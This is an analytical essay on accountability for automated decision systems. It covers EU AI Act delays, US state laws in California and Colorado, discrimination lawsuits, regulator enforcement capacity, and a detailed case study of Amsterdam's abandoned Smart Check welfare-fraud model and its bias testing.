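A regulator can act for people who don't know that software affected them, and can demand records that no claimant could get. The Dutch fine of almost €825 million against Uber shows how large penalties can be, but it came six years after the first complaint. Fines make less sense against public bodies, because taxpayers pay them. Under both the GDPR and the AI Act, each country decides how far regulators may fine its public authorities.

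Courts can stop a public body's unlawful use of automated systems without imposing a fine. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal held it unlawful. One reason was that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Bridges received no damages, but the ruling made clear to other forces that they had to check for such bias.

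Press and parliamentary scrutiny can do ministers more harm than any fine. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare-benefit scandal, which journalists and two members of parliament had pursued for years. Later that year, the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the same affair, but the fine moved public money from one part of the state to another. Such scrutiny depends on somebody staying interested for years, though, and most faulty systems never attract that much attention.

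### What the first policies lacked

*Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, was the first study to compare how governments were carrying out algorithmic accountability policies. It drew on more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, and on interviews with officials and campaigners in six countries, Amsterdam and New York City.

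Most agencies relied on voluntary measures or executive decrees rather than statutes. Few policies gave the public a formal role in designing or running them. Agencies mostly used impact assessments to assess themselves and often did not publish the results, and audits were occasional. Most policies had no plan for reporting outcomes, so outsiders could not tell whether the policies were working.

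The study identified six things that help a policy work:

- binding law and incentives inside the agency, with pressure from the press and campaigners
- clear definitions that every department shares
- a scope that fits the risk without rigid categories
- information detailed enough to use and suited to its readers
- public participation, with money and time set aside for it
- coordination between departments and levels of government

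These conclusions are reasonable, but they come largely from people who were running the policies or campaigning over them. The researchers concede that evidence of the policies' effects was limited, and they did not compare results with and without each factor. New York's hiring law later produced very few published audits, even though it was backed by a regulator and daily fines. Binding law may be necessary, but someone also has to look for breaches.

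### The EU postpones its main duties

The EU's AI Act has been binding law since 2024, but the duties that matter most to a benefits claimant have not started, so data protection law still mainly governs a benefits office that scores claims with a statistical model. Since February 2025 the Act has banned a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had to document them since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since the same day.

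The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, took effect on 27 July and delayed them. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including public benefits, credit scoring and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers logging, human oversight and the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27.

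Vendors can extend the delay further by lawfully selling one copy of a system before the rules start. They can then keep selling the same design without meeting the rules, as long as they make no significant change to it. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030, so a vendor could profit from leaving a bank's old scoring system unchanged when it should be improving it.

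The main argument for delay is that companies did not know how to comply. Vendors that follow official technical standards are presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament's timeline records the first relevant standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The regulation also cites the lack of national supervisors and the risk that compliance would cost far more than legislators had expected. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

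Opponents of delay answer that governments were creating a reason for it by missing their own deadlines. Governments should have named supervisors by August 2025, but in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), 31 civil-society organisations objected that almost none had done so. They warned that each further delay put people's rights and the Act's credibility at risk. By contrast, Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing its requirements does not fix them.

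The case for delay is fairly strong for vendors, who would otherwise have had to build to standards that had not been written, but much weaker for deployers. An office does not need a European standard to list the groups its system could harm or to tell claimants how to complain. Legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed only the product requirements.

The Act sets a maximum fine for breaches of a deployer's general duties, but its list of such breaches leaves out Article 27. Each country therefore has to decide what happens to a deployer that skips the assessment required by that article.

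The amending regulation makes audits easier by letting deployers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when other data wouldn't be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The benefits office could use such data to compare its false positive rates across groups, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

### California and Colorado

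Two American states will start enforcing rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, confirmed the date for both on 20 November and noted that the states set very different thresholds for coverage.

California's privacy agency wrote rules under the state's consumer privacy act for businesses that use software to replace or substantially replace human decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. A decision falls outside the rules only if a human reviewer can interpret the output, consider other relevant information and change the result. The act doesn't cover government agencies, and it exempts much of the data banks use for lending because federal financial privacy law already covers that data.

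Colorado rewrote its AI law before enforcing it. The 2024 act would have made deployers of high-risk systems manage risks, assess impacts and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed it once, from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

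The replacement gives people rights over individual decisions. A deployer must explain an adverse result, including the software's role, within 30 days, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). The person can then correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review. Vendors must tell deployers the software's intended uses, known limits and types of training data.

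| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Covers software that | Replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Materially influences the decision |
| Before the decision | Notice, and a right to opt out with exceptions | Notice |
| After the decision | Explanation on request | Explanation of any adverse result, correction, human review |
| Who enforces it | Privacy agency or attorney general | Attorney general |
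| Can people sue under these rules? | No | No |

Suppose a recruiter's software ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads the top 30 applications. Colorado's law would probably cover all 400 applicants, because software can influence a decision by ranking people. In California, the rules may not cover the top 30, because the recruiter used their own judgement. The other 370, whom nobody considered, should be able to ask for an explanation, although a hiring exception may prevent them from opting out beforehand.

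Colorado's law also divides liability between vendor and deployer according to fault in discrimination cases under state law. A vendor is liable only if the deployer used the product as intended. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the law also voids contract clauses that would make one party pay for the other's discriminatory use of the software. This should give a small employer some protection against a large vendor's standard terms.

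### Discrimination suits and federal opposition

Neither state's new rules let a rejected applicant sue, but older discrimination laws often do. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. He said more than a hundred employers using the software had rejected him. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

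Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 she allowed age claims to go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so even a small payment per person could add up to an enormous total.

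These preliminary rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated, but after them vendors can no longer assume that only their customers will be sued. A suit can also force a company to hand over test results that an audit law would let it withhold.

Lawsuits can lead companies to change how they use automated scores. Mary Louis, a Black tenant in Massachusetts who used a housing voucher, sued SafeRent after she was turned down for a flat because of a low score. In a 2024 settlement, SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop scoring voucher holders unless an independent reviewer validated the score. It admitted no wrongdoing. People can bring such cases only if they learn that a score counted against them, so notice matters even when it doesn't change the decision.

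The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also told officials to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states that had them. The order cited Colorado's act as an example of a law that might push AI systems to give false answers.

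Although an executive order cannot repeal a state law, a court can block its enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 Colorado act, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed the replacement 17 days later. Industry had lobbied against the act for two years, so the lawsuit was probably one of several reasons for the replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the same challenge could still delay the new law.

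### Australia's plan for government decisions

Australia is moving towards a law on automated decisions by federal agencies, which would go further than the notice duty in its Privacy Act. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead the work. The move follows the Robodebt royal commission, which recommended a consistent legal framework and a body with power to monitor and audit automated decision systems.

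The monitoring body is the more important half of the plan, because Robodebt's victims already had a right to appeal. If a body outside the department had been able to examine and suspend the averaging formula in 2016, the government might have avoided most of the debts. If the new body can only recommend changes, as an ombudsman does, a determined department could ignore it, much as Robodebt's department ignored the tribunal. The plan will not be binding unless Parliament passes it.

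### Regulators' powers and staff

| Regulator | Main powers | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for systems it supervises | Enter premises, copy records, order access to a system | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most others |
| National authorities under the AI Act | Request documents, evaluate systems, fine | The same ceilings |
| Data protection authorities under the GDPR | Investigate, order changes, stop the use of data | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
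| California's privacy agency | Audit businesses, order them to stop, fine | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
| Colorado's attorney general | Investigate, sue | $20,000 per violation |

The American penalties are small individually, but they can add up. If an employer failed to explain 500 rejections and a court counted each applicant as a separate violation, the maximum penalty in Colorado would be $10 million.

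A penalty deters offenders only if they expect to pay it. Suppose an employer saves $200,000 a year by skipping explanations and human review, and expects a $1 million penalty if caught. Breaking the law is cheaper unless the yearly chance of being caught is above 20%. Until 2030, Colorado also gives offenders 60 days to correct a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. An employer could therefore wait to comply until the state notifies it of a violation. The exception should cover anyone who ignored the law on purpose, but the state would have to prove intent.

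The chance of being caught depends largely on the regulator's staffing. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 employees, and Forkast puts the total at about 165 once a recruitment round is complete. Many work on general-purpose models, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates those models. The AI Office will not supervise a benefits office's own use of a system.

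That job belongs to national authorities, and some do not exist yet. On 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law, counted nine countries that had named both authorities the Act requires and six that had named neither. Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Danes had the right to complain about suspected breaches, but Denmark had not yet designated an office to receive the complaints.

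Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR enforcement, which is split among 27 national systems, some with under-resourced regulators. But for benefits, credit and hiring, the AI Act mostly leaves enforcement to national authorities, as the GDPR does. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) notes researchers' concern that this could make enforcement uneven across the EU.

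### Deterrence or paperwork

Business groups argue that strict duties deter useful software as well as harmful software. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the industry worried the 2024 act would make technology companies avoid the state. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that even the narrower law leaves too little time to prepare, because the final rules will come out shortly before they take effect. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replies that this promise is not binding and asks for a grace period of at least twelve months.

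Consumer advocates worry more about duties that companies can easily satisfy on paper. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked Colorado to strengthen the same rules. A company can meet a duty to give notice by adding a paragraph that few people read, whereas a duty to prevent discrimination would have made it change the system.

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, so it cannot settle the argument over whether companies would leave. Crenshaw fairly criticizes the state for publishing no estimate of what the rules would cost, but without one, the industry's predictions also lack supporting figures.

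The best evidence of deterrence comes from a different field, mobile apps. Rebecca Janssen and co-authors (2022) estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps in Google's store and halved the arrival of new ones. This suggests that broad privacy rules can have a real downside. But many of the apps that disappeared had few users, and an app developer can leave a market far more easily than a benefits agency can stop paying benefits.

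Automated credit scoring became standard among American lenders even though they had to notify applicants of the reasons for refusals, perhaps because scoring saved so much money that the notices were a minor expense.

New York's hiring law is more direct evidence for the worry about paperwork, since employers could avoid the law by playing down their software's role. But one company told researchers it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, so even a weak law may deter some employers from using them. Whether that was a loss depends on how well the company's tools worked, which nobody outside it knows.

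On this evidence, the content of a duty probably matters more than its strictness. Measuring false positive rates takes some staff time and can reveal a serious fault, while a long narrative assessment may take more time and reveal less. Regulators could test this by recording how much time and money each duty takes and how many systems organisations change or withdraw because of it. California and Colorado would be good places to do so because their different rules start on the same day, but researchers would need to survey employers and lenders before 1 January for a baseline.

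## A framework applied in full: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a model called Smart Check to pick benefit applications for investigation. Officials took most of the precautions described in earlier sections, ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and dropped it that November. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the MIT Technology Review story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the tests and figures behind it.

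### What the city wanted to fix

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators. They may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced, which may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

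Officials wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real errors in more of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Officials also had in mind the childcare-benefit scandal and the city's own "Fraud Scorecard", an older system that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

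### The model and its inputs

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which scores each fact about an applicant separately and adds up the scores. The model flagged anyone whose total was above 0.56. Staff could see how much each fact had contributed, much as with the benefits office's points formula.

In the Dutch law journal article *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) compare Amsterdam's model with one that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021, which combined more than 60 characteristics in a way that is much harder to disentangle. They consider Amsterdam's model easier to explain but still partly opaque, because the score for each fact comes from statistics that an applicant could hardly challenge. They also found no explanation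 of why the city had not considered simpler rules. A comparison of the kind Rudin recommends would have filled this gap in an otherwise careful design.

The model used 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, income, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Postcodes can suggest a person's ethnic background, and the designers knew that other inputs might do the same less obviously.

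The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned only from cases of people whom staff had already found suspicious. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### Reviews and objections

The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch national register, describes the planned human checks. One employee would decide whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would be trained to use the model's output and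 given instructions meant to stop them from trusting it too much.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, some two years after the design work began. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, summarises the council's objections:

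- Treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and some other inputs and continued the project. This addressed much of the first objection but not the second, because even a perfectly fair model would have processed every applicant's data to find that 3%. As for democratic control, the elected city council learned of the trial only in March 2023, the month officials had set for its start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

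### Tests before the trial

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first version on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were right. The model was 14% more likely to flag men wrongly than women, and almost twice as likely to flag people with a non-Western nationality wrongly as people with a Western one. Lighthouse gives these figures for the first version:

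| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it judged fairness by the measure in the second row. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off on that measure and 70% worse off on the false positive rate. Dutch applicants did worse on the measure in the last row.

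The second and third rows differ so much because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants in this data had sound applications, about 40% compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. Even if the city had reduced wrong flags to 14% of all applicants in each group, the model would have flagged about 35% of sound non-Dutch applications and 26% of sound Dutch ones. As in the benefits office, the false positive rate would have been the better measure.

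To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that warranted investigation, it gave less weight to those involving people with non-Western nationalities and more to those involving people with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that did not warrant investigation. Nationality was not an input to the model, but the new weights weakened the link the model had learned between errors and circumstances common among non-Western applicants. After the change, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

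The team did not try to correct any other gap. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants had widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that equal results for migrants overall could still hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

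Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers. They were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, almost the opposite of the first model's pattern. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than staff at picking applications worth investigating. These results gave the city reasonable grounds to try the corrected model on live applications.

### The live trial

The city says the trial began in April 2023, while Lighthouse says it began in June. The trial ended that summer. This time investigators acted on the flags, so a wrong flag could lead to a real investigation.

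The corrected model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and these were hardly more likely to find a problem than the ones caseworkers started. Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low because problems were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

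The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's figures also came from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the trial, but according to the magazine story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse is right, the model was compared with caseworkers' screening of earlier applications, which is weaker evidence than a comparison on the same applications.

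Calling the gap between men and women "inconclusive" may be fair. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women, 18 more than the number of men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model made many more wrong flags, the same percentage gap would be less likely to be due to chance.

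Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination and wanted about another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, though the figure is rough because existing staff did much of the work. The projected savings would have covered this in under three months, but nothing in the trial suggested that the city would achieve them.

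### Whether the process worked

Amsterdam's trial could be called a success because the city looked for faults, found some and stopped after a few months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam's trial covered fewer than 1,600 applications, whereas the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years in the childcare-benefit scandal.

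If the process worked, though, it was more because of the measurements than the reviews. The data protection officer, the commission and Deloitte had all approved the project, and its problems showed up only when staff counted wrong flags among live applicants. When the city dropped the possibly unfair model, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own test had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a decision to go back to the analog process", which he says has its own biases. The city has not made the human screening any fairer, and it has several times postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

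The Participation Council's experience supports a harsher judgement. Its members called for an end to the project in March 2022, two months before the first bias test and about a year before the trial. Groot Wassink eventually stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, which was one of the council's main concerns. The city's estimate covers the whole project, so nobody can tell how much the city would have saved by stopping when the council asked.

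De Koning doubts that the council would ever have approved Smart Check, because feelings about the benefits system ran too high. That may be true, but a refusal still counts as an answer, even when it is certain. In its defence, the city did remove inputs from the model on the council's advice. In Bovens's terms, the council could question officials and pass judgement, but it could not impose consequences. Its members influenced the model's design but had no say in whether the city built it. If elected councillors had voted on the advice before the city paid for further development, the objections would have had some force, and the decision would have stayed with people whom voters can remove.

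### Whether the aim was wrong

De Zwart thinks better consultation would not have saved the project. In November 2023 he advised the city to end it because the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also questions whether a government should use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms, and it wants public bodies to stop using them now, before any ban (Van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

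The trial supports de Zwart's point about usefulness, since its investigations were barely better targeted than before. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said its members "distrusted it from the start". She and other advocates thought the city should have worked on problems that troubled recipients more, including the rising cost of living and officials' distrust of them. De Zwart suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

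Other specialists do not call for a ban, and the court in the SyRI case did not impose one. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation in which Meuwese, Parie and Voogt have roles, considers profiling of welfare recipients acceptable under strict conditions and favours combining it with random checks and selection by staff. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, finds it difficult to say whether governments should stop altogether. She argues that they should address the causes of discrimination instead of adding a correction at the end, and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

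If Amsterdam banned algorithms, it would still have to decide whom to check. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which treated people equally but intruded on all of them. Random checks would spread the burden evenly, but if 3% of applications are fraudulent, 100 random investigations would disturb about 97 people who had not committed fraud. This is a good argument for selecting some applications on suspicion, but a much weaker one for using machine learning to do so, because Amsterdam never compared Smart Check with a short list of published rules.

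### What the open records revealed

Outsiders can debate these results only because Amsterdam released them. When Lighthouse asked for the code and documents in early 2023, the city supplied them immediately. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests and city staff ran them on the real data. The journalists received only totals, which covered eight demographic characteristics at three stages, for the model before and after reweighting. From these, the journalists found the widening gap for parents, which the city had missed because it never checked whether applicants had children.

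This arrangement required the journalists to trust the city's figures, although they saw no sign of tampering. It also depended on the city's goodwill. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes the city's openness to officials' confidence at the time that they had built a fair system. An agency with doubts about its model has less reason to cooperate. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, describes how Rotterdam officials accidentally sent reporters key information about their model. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) had to file public-records requests with ten Dutch municipalities for their impact assessments and bias analyses.

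The national register would have been a poor substitute. Amsterdam last changed its entry for Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after dropping the model. The entry lists the model as "out of use" but still describes it as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. It doesn't include the trial's results or explain why the city dropped the model.
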